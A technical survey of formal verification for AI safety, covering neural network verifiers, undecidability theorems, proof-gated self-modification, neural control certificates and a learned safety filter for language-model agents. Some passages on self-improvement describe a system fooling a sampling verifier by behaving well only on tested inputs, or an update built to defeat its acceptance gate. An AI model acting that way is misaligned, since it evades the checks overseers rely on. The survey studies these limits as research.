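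The sentence classifiers in the competition are an attempt at this. Some of them are meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. The designers take such a question and generate variants with typing errors, swapped words and new phrasings. A language model turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The designers then draw the smallest box that contains all the lists, and the verifier must prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

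α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a proof covers only the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produces the numbers. A new phrasing may fall outside the box. In the other direction, a counterexample may be a point that no actual sentence produces, so the result can be unfair to the classifier as well.

Verifying a frontier model would require a property ψ such as "this text doesn't help anyone make a weapon". Developers could train a second network to judge the text and try to verify the two networks together, but the proof would show only that the judge never objects, so it would be only as reliable as the judge. In the terms of *The Singapore Consensus*, this would be verification without validation, because developers would know that the system met its specification but not that the specification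 captured what they needed.

The gaps need different remedies. Closing the size gap would make it possible to prove simple properties of large models, such as that a synonym never changes a yes-or-no answer. Such proofs would be useful, but they wouldn't prove that the model is safe. Some researchers try to prove a weaker claim, a bound on the probability of a bad output, as in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), but they too need a definition of "bad".

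### Rounding

Computers round numbers, so a proof about the exact network may not hold for the network that people run, as Szász and colleagues' example showed. The competition's organisers face a milder version of this problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated a property's constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the relaxed one, and both answers could count as right.

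In 2026 a counterexample's input had to obey the rules exactly, and the organisers recomputed its output with one fixed version of standard software. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but its answer couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference software also rounds, so no verdict on a borderline input holds on every machine.

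A verifier can allow for its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT, which came third, keeps its bounds sound despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. This accounts for rounding in the verifier's calculation, but not in the deployed network. Large models run on many chips at once, which can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the matrix products of a two-layer network between two GPUs, their bounds shifted by about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

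Shifts that small are usually manageable. Suppose a proof shows that the correct label always scores at least 0.01 higher than any other label. If engineers can also prove that rounding never changes any score by more than 0.001, the network will still choose the correct label on the real machine. They would have to prove the rounding limit for the actual hardware and software, and repeat the analysis after any update that changes the arithmetic. A network designed to magnify rounding errors would correctly fail this analysis. For a very deep network, the provable limit on rounding might be too loose to be useful, for the same reason that the other bounds are.

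### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

General-purpose verification tools don't use information about how a particular network works. Mechanistic interpretability might supply that information and make the proofs shorter. Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained very small transformers to pick the largest of K numbers, then looked for proofs of lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

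The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers there are about 17 million sequences of four and about 10¹⁸ sequences of ten. A shorter proof uses an explanation of the model's mechanism to cover many sequences at once, but it gives a looser bound. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on models from 151 training runs. They found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was leftover noise in the weights. Each bit is small, but the proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst way unless someone can explain why they don't.

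This approach has an advantage over robustness proofs because average accuracy over all inputs doesn't depend on a list of example pictures. But the task was simple enough for a single line of ordinary code to perform perfectly, and a language model has no equally clear definition of a right answer. A minimum average accuracy also provides little information about the rare failures that matter for safety.

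More recent work tries to prove less so that it can handle real language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the stand-in networks that researchers use to read a model's internal states. A stand-in reproduces what one layer computes, or the state it passes on, using a long list of features, each with a label people can understand. Only a few features are active at a time. An auditor who sees features about growing a pathogen might refuse a request. In one of the paper's examples, a small rewording makes features about workplace culture dominate instead, and the auditor would allow the request.

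In GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, replacing one word with a synonym could change which features were strongest. In the worst layer, the overlap between the twenty strongest features before and after the swap could fall to 27 percent. A change in the features doesn't always mean the stand-in is wrong, because the swap may have changed the model's computation too. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21 percent of these swaps.

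Ladner and Althoff therefore also prove a limit on how far the stand-in's output can be from the real one, for every point in a region around a sentence. For the first layer, they can typically prove that no number in the output is off by more than 1, which is about as much as a rewording changes the model's own states. The limit gets looser in later layers. Direct attacks also find larger errors there, so the verifier's imprecision is not the only cause.

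Each of these proofs covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they build each layer's input region from sample sentences instead of computing everything the earlier layers could output. To verify a whole model, they plan to verify each block separately and then check that everything one block can output lies within the region verified for the next. If this holds for every block, the proofs combine into one proof for the whole model. It currently doesn't hold, and for the sixth layer of GPT-2, the region they can use is about five times too small.

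*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves still narrower claims, such as which token gets the most weight from an attention head, one of the parallel units that carry out attention. The proof can skip the softmax, because softmax never changes which score is largest. The method also replaces the usual ball around a sentence with a region shaped to fit actual paraphrases. In BERT-tiny, a miniature language model, this made it possible to distinguish two attention heads that looked the same in proofs based on balls. Results like this help to test explanations of a model, but they are far from a proof about what the model will write.

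### Training a network to be verifiable

Optimists reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that verifiers struggle with networks nobody designed for verification, and that developers could change how they train them. In *certified training*, the training program computes bounds on the network's outputs and penalises the network for loose bounds as well as wrong answers. This tends to produce weights that make the outputs easy to bound.

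A large neural network can be verified directly, but doing so has drawbacks. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers produced by current certified training methods. In the table, "provably correct" means the classifier labels the image correctly and α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the label. "Unsettled" means the tool ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct | Provably correct | Unsettled |
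|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels in 255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels in 255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels in 255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level in 255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and networks trained in the ordinary way classify more than 95 percent of them correctly. Certified training lowers that accuracy by about 12 percentage points when the network must withstand changes to an image that people can barely see, and by nearly 40 points when the changes are four times as large. Few companies would accept such a loss in a product, but it might be acceptable in a component that guards something dangerous, if the component's job is simple enough.

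The wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has fewer provably correct answers. It may still be the more robust of the two. If it proved robust in every unsettled case, it would reach 74.6 percent, against 72.6 for the standard network. Nobody knows whether it would, because the verifier runs out of time twice as often on the wide network, even though the networks were trained to be easier to verify. Across all six networks in the study, 2,994 of 60,000 cases remained unsettled.

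Retraining a helper network has fewer drawbacks. Ladner and Althoff retrained one of GPT-2's stand-ins in a similar way and reduced the proved error by about 90 percent. The stand-in also became easier to interpret because it used fewer features at a time. GPT-2 itself did not change, so it lost no ability but became no more robust. Even after the retraining, they could prove robustness to rewording for only two or three of the twenty strongest features. They consider designing language models for verification promising, and list doing so without losing capability as an open problem.

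The difficulty of verifying a network may not be inevitable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theoretical work showing that, in principle, there is a network that does nearly the same job as a given one and can be verified with simple intervals. The known construction is probably exponential in size, so it isn't practical, but the result means that the difficulty depends partly on how a network is written and not only on what it computes. The competition includes an example of the reverse, a program called Relusplitter that rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify.

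The network from the start of this section shows the helpful direction. Add one neuron and compute

y′ = 1 − relu(1 − relu(x) − relu(−x)).

For x between −1 and 1, this is still the absolute value of x. But a ReLU is never negative, so y′ can't exceed 1, and even plain interval arithmetic can prove it. The extra neuron caps the output, as a simple safety filter would. Ordinary software after the network could apply the same cap without anyone verifying the network. When a property limits only the output, enforcing it is usually much easier than proving that a trained network already satisfies it. Robustness is different because it depends on how the outputs for many inputs compare, and a filter handles one input at a time.

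## What undecidability theorems rule out

A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so verifying one is at worst very slow. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is harder to verify, because a program can run forever, and for some questions about programs no general method works, however long it runs. Several researchers conclude that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general AI system.

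### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, concerns what programs do, such as "never sends an email", rather than how their text looks, such as "has fewer than 100 lines". If some programs have a given behaviour and others lack it, then that property is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the behaviour.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for "never sends an email". To find out whether a program A stops on an input i, we could write a new program that does two things:

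1. It runs A on i in a sandbox, from which A can't send anything.
2. It then sends an email.

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever send an email. Suppose one could. For any program A, we could write a new program that simulates A and sends an email if and only if the simulation stops. The checker's answer for the new program would then tell us whether A stops, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible. The same argument works for other behaviours.

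The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker can still be right about many programs and answer "unknown" for the rest, and people can still prove properties of particular programs. For example, whether a program correctly adds any two binary numbers is undecidable in general, but Michaud and colleagues proved that the program they extracted from a small network does, and their proof covers infinitely many inputs.

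### The case against certifying a fixed system

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that a truly general AI must be able to compute anything a computer can, and that its safety therefore can't be certified. For a system that doesn't change, the argument combines Rice's theorem with two other theorems.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that if an algorithm can list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved from those axioms. An AI system could therefore be safe even if its safety cannot be proved from the chosen axioms.

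Real computers are finite, so a verifier could in principle check every state of one particular machine. But by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure, so no general method can certify safety across all possible finite machines. The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program, one can write a logical sentence that describes a complete run, from start to stop, as a finite table. If the program never stops, no such table exists, so the sentence's negation holds in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all statements that hold in every finite structure would therefore eventually identify every program that never stops. Running programs identifies the ones that do stop, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

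Gumbau Mezquita correctly concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all such systems, but guaranteed safe AI doesn't need such a verifier. Its proponents already accept incomplete verifiers, and the operator of one data centre doesn't need a guarantee about every possible computer.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem weakens one argument for formal proof. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that because computers are finite, a safety property that has no proof must have a violation. This holds for a single machine of known size but fails for a design that has to work on machines of every size, because no proof system can prove everything that is true of all finite structures.

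*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also argues from Gödel's and Turing's results that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But a laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, including some that nobody can analyse, and its calculator app is still predictable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) more carefully accepts that particular systems may be easy to verify, and questions only whether a general procedure could certify alignment in open-ended use.

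### A program that its verifier can't certify

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, construct a specific program that defeats a given verifier. Suppose a verifier A always gives one of the answers "halts", "doesn't halt" or "don't know". Compare two programs:

- Program 1 prints "hello" and stops.
- Program 2 runs A on the text of Program 2. If A answers "halts", Program 2 loops forever. Otherwise it stops.

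Program 1 obviously halts. For Program 2, assume that A never gives a wrong answer. If A answered "halts", Program 2 would loop forever and the answer would be wrong. So A doesn't answer "halts", and Program 2 halts. We have proved that Program 2 halts, but A can never prove it.

Panigrahy and Sharan turn this into a theorem about AI. They call a system *safe* if it never makes a false claim, *trusted* if people assume it is safe, and an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. No system can be all three, because a human who trusts the system can solve Program 2 and the system can't. The problem remains under time limits. For any limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it won't stop within T steps, but a safe verifier must run for almost T steps to give that answer.

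This definition of AGI is extremely demanding, since failing to solve a single puzzle disqualifies a system. The human's advantage comes entirely from being allowed to assume that A is safe. A second verifier with the same assumption could also certify Program 2, although there would be another program it could not certify. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is about the worst case and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

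A gatekeeper could reject Program 2 without excluding anything useful. If someone needed the program, they could limit the loop to a million steps. Program 2 would then halt whatever A output, and A could certify it without contradiction.

### Systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues want to make such limits a general requirement. They accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, and conclude that developers should build AI systems from proven parts. If the parts have the desired property and the ways of combining them preserve it, developers can construct infinitely many systems that have it. Melo and colleagues see this as support for Tegmark and Omohundro.

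A language model might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so ordinary software cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent runs the model inside another loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter, or a utility function in which the penalty for elapsed time eventually exceeds any reward. The counter seems much safer, because the utility function only works if the system maximises it.

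After the model halts, a gatekeeper can check its output with a *judge* function and replace anything unacceptable with a harmless default, so the combined system provably satisfies the judge.

Guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable only if the number of possible inputs is also finite. Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting is enough. But for any program A, one can write a second program that, on input n, runs A for n steps and outputs "unsafe" if A has stopped by then and "safe" otherwise. This second program always halts, but it is safe on all inputs only if A never stops, so deciding whether it is safe would solve the halting problem.

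If input length is limited, a verifier could in principle try every input, but there are far too many possible prompts, even short ones. In practice the protection would come from the judge, which only has to examine the outputs that occur. Someone still has to define the judge, and one that sees a single output at a time could approve every step of a harmful plan. Melo and colleagues stress that halting makes a system easier to examine but does not make it aligned.

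### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita objects that such a limit helps only with a fixed machine, while a general AI may rewrite itself. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version x of a system into the next version, Φ(x), and suppose Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under some further technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

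Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if we know the present one is. If so, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing could have a lasting certificate.

The inference fails in the paper's own example. In that example, "safe" means that a program halts on every input, and the update makes every program run forever on all inputs except 0. If the present version is safe, the next one never is, so the question of whether a safe program stays safe is trivial to answer. The undecidable question is whether the present version is safe, and the inference starts from the premise that we already know the answer.

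A system can also keep changing and remain provably safe. Suppose "safe" means always answering with a single digit. The first version answers 0 to everything, and each update raises the answer by one, returning to 0 after 9. The behaviour keeps changing, but every version is safe. The update rule can make other programs unsafe, as the theorem requires, while keeping these safe.

No algorithm can certify completely unrestricted self-modification in advance. If the next version begins by running an arbitrary program that the present version picked, its safety may depend on whether that program halts.

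### A proof for every version

Nobody has to predict the updates if each new version needs its own proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* (2003), an early design of this kind, rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the change is an improvement. By induction, if the first version is safe, and a fixed checker that the system can't alter or bypass admits only versions with a valid safety proof, then every version that runs is safe. This answers Gumbau Mezquita's objection that a chain of separate certificates never adds up to a lasting one. But nobody can guarantee that another version will always pass.

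*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any such gate, the paper constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that requires proofs never accepts a false improvement, but it misses infinitely many real ones. Missing them isn't a failure of safety, though a company competing with others might find it hard to accept.

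Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor must be as capable as the system it supervises, and so needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This assumes that a verifier samples the system's behaviour. A system can fool any such verifier by behaving well on the finite set of inputs the verifier tests. But a proof checker reads the program and the proof, which are both finite even when the proof covers infinitely many inputs. The checker can be far simpler than the system that wrote them.

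The regress returns if the system is allowed to replace its own proof checker. Suppose version 2 will act on anything provable from certain axioms. To show that this is safe, version 1 must prove that those axioms never prove a falsehood. If the axioms are consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that version 1 can't prove this from the same axioms. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid it by letting AI write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker".

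The proofs must also be about the right property. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that a gate accepts because each raises the score on a timed test. With ten tasks, the first version can do them all, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes the system fast enough at one task but unable to do another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the system can do only five of the ten tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit.

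### Whether probabilistic bounds avoid the theorems

Making the verifier random doesn't help. If it tosses coins and has at most a one-in-three chance of error on any update, an ordinary program could work through all the possible coin tosses and take the majority answer, which would always be right. Moser and colleagues have shown that no such program exists. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a verifier that gives probabilities, which must be within 0.25 of the truth. They prove that some program halts with probability at least 0.99 even though the verifier always declines to answer.

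Probabilistic safety properties also describe behaviour, and they are no easier to decide in general. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it fails with probability below 0.002. But a barrier function can prove that bound for a particular system, as it did for the cart with the bumpy steering.

Statistical testing does work on any program, because it estimates how often the program fails instead of proving that it never will. A long series of runs without a failure puts a statistical upper bound on the failure rate, but, as with the self-driving car's test miles, only for inputs similar to those tested. The bound also covers only failures that occur within the time limit of each run.

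Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, require statistical evidence of improvement for each self-modification and limit the total risk of error across all of them. For example, the system could allow a 0.5 percent chance of error on the first update, 0.25 percent on the second, and so on, keeping the total below 1 percent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker guarantee than a proof. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds the condition that the range of models the system can become must stay limited relative to the available data.

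A fixed risk budget can also nearly stop improvement. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a gate that scores each update for safety. In one example, the scores of safe and unsafe updates follow bell curves centred one standard deviation apart. With a total risk budget of 1 over a million updates, each unsafe update is allowed only a one-in-a-million chance of passing. This puts the threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score and 3.75 above the average safe score. Only about 87 in a million safe updates would then pass, whereas a verifier that could prove half of them safe would accept 500,000.

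Scrivens's simplest verifier limits how far an update can move the system's parameters. If the present system has a safety margin m, and changing its parameters by a distance d changes its behaviour by at most L·d, then any change smaller than m/L is safe. In a test on GPT-2, this rule accepted about 35 percent of safe updates and no unsafe ones, although Scrivens had to estimate L instead of proving it. Every version the rule accepts stays close to the originally verified one. Going further requires verifying a new starting point, which is still difficult for a large network.

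## Learned safety certificates checked by proof

Small neural networks are much easier to verify than large ones, and a small network can be useful if it is only used to certify something else. In control theory, finding a barrier function is usually the hard part. Researchers now train a neural network to act as one and check it with a formal verifier. They call such a network a *neural certificate*. It only has to satisfy a few inequalities, so it is clear what the verifier must prove, whereas this is rarely clear for a language model.

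### The train-and-check loop

In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), Abate, Ahmed and colleagues train neural networks to be *Lyapunov functions*, which engineers use to show that a system settles down. Like energy, a Lyapunov function V is zero at the system's resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls whenever the system is away from that point. A system that starts where V is low therefore stays there, so a Lyapunov function also marks out safe sets.

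In the paper's main example, two quantities x and y change at the rates

dx/dt = −x + xy and dy/dt = −y,

and the program looks for a V that works everywhere within 100 units of the origin. The network has two hidden neurons that square their inputs. The program then repeats three steps:

1. A learner trains the network until V meets the conditions at a finite set of sample points.
2. A solver called Z3 searches the whole circle for a point where V breaks a condition.
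3. If Z3 finds such a point, the program adds it to the samples, along with 20 random points nearby, and goes back to step 1. If Z3 proves that no such point exists, V is a Lyapunov function.

We can follow the loop by hand with candidates of the form V = x² + cy², which this network can represent. V changes at the rate 2x²(y − 1) − 2cy². With c = 1, the point (10, 2) is a counterexample, because V rises there at a rate of 200 − 8 = 192. Raising c to 100 fixes that point, but V still rises at (90, 2). With c = 2,500, no counterexamples remain. (y − 2)² is never negative, so y − 1 is at most y²/4. When y isn't zero, x² is below 10,000, so 2x²(y − 1) is less than 5,000y² and V falls. When y is zero, the rate is −2x², so V falls again. The program of Abate and colleagues also needed two counterexamples and three rounds.

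This V falls everywhere in the circle, but it guarantees that the system stays in the circle only if the system starts in the ellipse x² + 2,500y² ≤ 10,000, which extends to 100 in the x direction and only 2 in the y direction. From x = y = 50, the system goes far outside the circle before it returns.

The loop may also never end, because each new candidate can fail somewhere else. Abate and colleagues stop it after 100 rounds. On four systems with two or three variables, it succeeded in 0.29 to 33 seconds, and checking took nearly all of the time in the slowest case. It covered regions with radii of 100 to 1,000, while an earlier method, Neural Lyapunov Control, covered only a radius of 1 on the same systems. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) uses the same kind of loop to find barrier functions.

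### Covering the gaps in a grid

Z3 can check the condition exactly for this network because squaring keeps V a polynomial. For other networks, one can check it at the points of a grid and require a safety margin that covers the gaps between them. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) does this for systems with random disturbances, where V has to fall on average at each step.

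The margin depends on how steep the functions are. Suppose V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, the controller's action by at most L_π, and the next state by at most L_f per unit of change in the present state and action. Now take any state within a distance τ of a grid point:

- Its V differs from the grid point's by at most L_V·τ.
- Its action differs by at most L_π·τ, so its next state differs by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ.
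- V at the next state therefore differs by at most L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)τ.

Together, the two differences in V are at most τK, where

K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

If the average V after one step is below the present V by more than τK at every grid point, then V also falls on average at every state in between, so checking finitely many points is enough to prove the decrease for infinitely many states. With L_V = 5, L_f = L_π = 1 and τ = 0.01, K is 15 and V has to fall by more than 0.15 on average at each grid point.

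A finer grid needs a smaller margin but has more points. Halving the spacing multiplies their number by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. With 100 points per dimension and a computer that checks a million points per second, the cost grows like this:

| Dimensions | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 32 billion years |

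### Proving a probability

Žikelić and colleagues use a certificate from *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), which trains it together with the controller. The certificate is a function V of the system's state. V is at most 1 where the system starts and at least λ wherever it is unsafe, and it falls on average until the system reaches its target. The probability of reaching an unsafe state before the target is therefore at most 1/λ, by the same averaging argument that gives the stochastic bound in control theory.

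Žikelić and colleagues improve this bound. If V shrinks on average by a factor γ at each step, and the system needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state, the probability of reaching one is at most γᴺ/λ. For example, suppose λ is 100, γ is 0.99, and V can rise by at most 0.5 per step. Getting from 1 to 100 then takes at least 198 steps, and the bound drops from 1 percent to about 0.14 percent.

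They tested the method on a simulated agent that must cross a floor of nine rooms without touching a wall while random pushes disturb it. The state is the agent's two-dimensional position. A single controller for the whole trip sometimes hit a wall, and the method could prove nothing about it. The program then split the trip into shorter stages, with up to four hours of computing for each, and found a three-stage route that it could verify. The proved success probabilities for the three stages were 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 percent, which multiply to about 33 percent for the whole route.

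A guarantee of 33 percent is too weak for any safety purpose. The true figure is probably much higher, because the agent never touched a wall in the runs the paper plots.

Still, the experiment shows that deduction and probability are less opposed than the two camps suggest. The 33 percent describes the random pushes, but the check itself is deterministic and tests whether the inequality holds at every grid point. A neural certificate can therefore allow for noise, as Perrier wants, and still come from an untrusted system, as Tegmark and Omohundro want, although people must again trust a large verifier program.

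### Splitting only where necessary

A uniform grid wastes computation, because in most places the condition holds by a wide margin. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) start with a few large regions and compute linear bounds over each, as neural network verifiers do. When the bounds are too loose to show whether the condition holds in a region, they split it in two along its longest edge and compute new bounds for each half.

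The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall, and that rate is the slope of h multiplied by the system's velocity. The verifier therefore has to bound the slope of the network as well as its output, and then the product of two varying quantities, the same difficulty that attention causes in transformers. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

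ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. If both range from 1 to 2, the bound at a = b = 1.5 is 2, while the true product is 2.25. The gap shrinks as the regions get smaller.

Vertovec and colleagues verified all six of their test networks on a gaming graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. For comparison, they gave the networks to dReal, a general-purpose solver, where it was applicable:

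| Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | Not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not applicable |

The largest network took less than three minutes, while one of the smallest took 36 minutes because the system it certifies is harder. A harder system has more states where the condition only just holds, and checking those states requires small regions. Faster network verification therefore helps, but it doesn't remove the difficulty of certifying high-dimensional systems.

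Engineers can use a verified barrier function of this type in a safety filter that works with any controller. The certificate of Žikelić and colleagues covers only one controller, and engineers must repeat the check if they retrain it.

General neural network verifiers are also becoming useful here. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses α,β-CROWN to check learned Lyapunov functions, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial for control engineers who want to do the same.

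### Circuits

The most practical results so far come from chip design. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) proves circuit properties that must hold forever, which no finite test can show. One such property is that a buffer that fills and empties in turn will always become full again.

The certificate is a function whose whole-number value counts down to the next time the buffer is full, from 14 just after it was last full to 1 when it is full again. If the buffer never became full again, the value would have to keep falling forever, which is impossible because it can't go below 1. A neural network learns this function from random runs of the circuit, and a solver then checks every possible step. The check also covers rounding, because the program first converts the network to whole-number arithmetic.

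With hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons, the method completed 180 of 194 tasks within five hours each. The best commercial tool in the comparison completed 156, and the two academic tools completed 117 and 57. But the method failed on all ten tasks for a video display circuit, where training got stuck, while the commercial tool completed all ten.

Training usually took less than five minutes, and only four tasks needed a counterexample and retraining. Training was faster than checking on 97 percent of tasks, which complicates the idea that certificates are hard to find and easy to check. Checking this certificate is still easier than proving the property without one.

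Circuits suit the method unusually well. The solver can analyze bits without checking each state in turn, so it doesn't need a grid. The design file also describes exactly how the circuit's logic behaves, whereas the equations for a car are always approximate.

### Composing certificates

One way to handle a high-dimensional system is to certify its parts separately. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) works out when the separate certificates can be combined into one for the whole system. Each part has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. If the guarantees of the connected parts imply their assumptions about one another, the combined system also has a certificate.

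For Lyapunov functions, yes-or-no assumptions aren't enough, because the parts can disturb one another by different amounts. Suppose two parts have Lyapunov functions V₁ and V₂, and each part disturbs the other with strength p:

dV₁/dt ≤ −V₁ + pV₂

dV₂/dt ≤ −V₂ + pV₁

Adding the two lines gives

d(V₁ + V₂)/dt ≤ −(1 − p)(V₁ + V₂).

If p is ½, the sum V₁ + V₂ keeps falling and is a Lyapunov function for the whole system. If p is 2, each part still settles on its own, but together they can drive each other to ever larger values. *Slack* is Capucci and Myers's term for the share of the decay that the connections use up, and their rule requires some decay to be left over.

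A system with six variables needs a grid of 10¹² points. Splitting it into three parts, each with two variables and one input, would reduce this to 10⁶ points per part, or three million in total. This works only if the parts disturb one another weakly enough, and someone has to find a good way to divide the system.

Capucci and Myers present a mathematical theory without experiments and leave the software to future work. They hope to extend the rule to certificates that bound probabilities. ARIA, the British research agency that funded their paper, also contributed to the work on circuits.

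### The need for known dynamics

Each of these checks requires a description of how the system behaves. Žikelić and colleagues must know the system's equations, how steep they are, and how the random disturbances are distributed. They mention a method that learns a stochastic barrier function without this knowledge, but it has no verification step and so provides no guarantee.

The check still works with a slightly wrong model if the model's error has a known bound. If the true next state is always within ε of the predicted one, the values of V at the two states differ by at most L_V·ε, so adding that amount to the required margin is enough. With L_V = 5 and ε = 0.01, V must fall by 0.05 more at each step than the original check required, so a certificate that only just passed that check will fail the stricter one.

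Vertovec and colleagues point out that their bounds also work when the dynamics model is a neural network. Engineers could then learn the model from data and prove a certificate for it, but they would still need a value of ε that holds in every state, including states the data don't cover. There is less to learn if only one quantity is unknown, like the road friction in the simulation of Wang and colleagues.

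Engineers can measure the error for a robot arm and add a generous allowance. They can't yet do this for a person acting on a chatbot's advice, because nobody can list the state variables that V would take as inputs.

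## Control theory and statistics applied to language models

Pandya and colleagues use text as the state, so they do not have to list state variables. Like the AI agent, their safety filter reads the recent history of observations (such as the text of a web page) and the agent's actions. They define failure by what happens in the world, not by what the agent writes. For a shopping agent, the margin ℓ is the user's budget minus the total in the cart, so it turns negative when the agent overspends.

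### A safety filter that reads text

The filter relies on the value function from reachability analysis, the smallest margin that the best policy will ever reach. No grid can cover all possible texts, so Pandya and colleagues train a language model to estimate the value by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions in a simulator and learns from the results. The training aims at this equation:

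Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Q is the value of taking action a after the text history z, and s′ and z′ are the state of the world and the history one step later. With γ = 1, the equation is the step-by-step equation for V from reachability analysis, written for actions instead of states. A γ slightly below 1 makes it suitable for standard training methods.

The resulting model, ReGuard, is a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters. It lets a proposed action through if Q is positive, and otherwise replaces it with one of its own that it rates as safer. Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard in three simulations.

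In the driving simulation, the controller reads a description of the car's position and the nearby obstacles, and chooses to steer left, right or straight on. Each controller in this table drove by itself:

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
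| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

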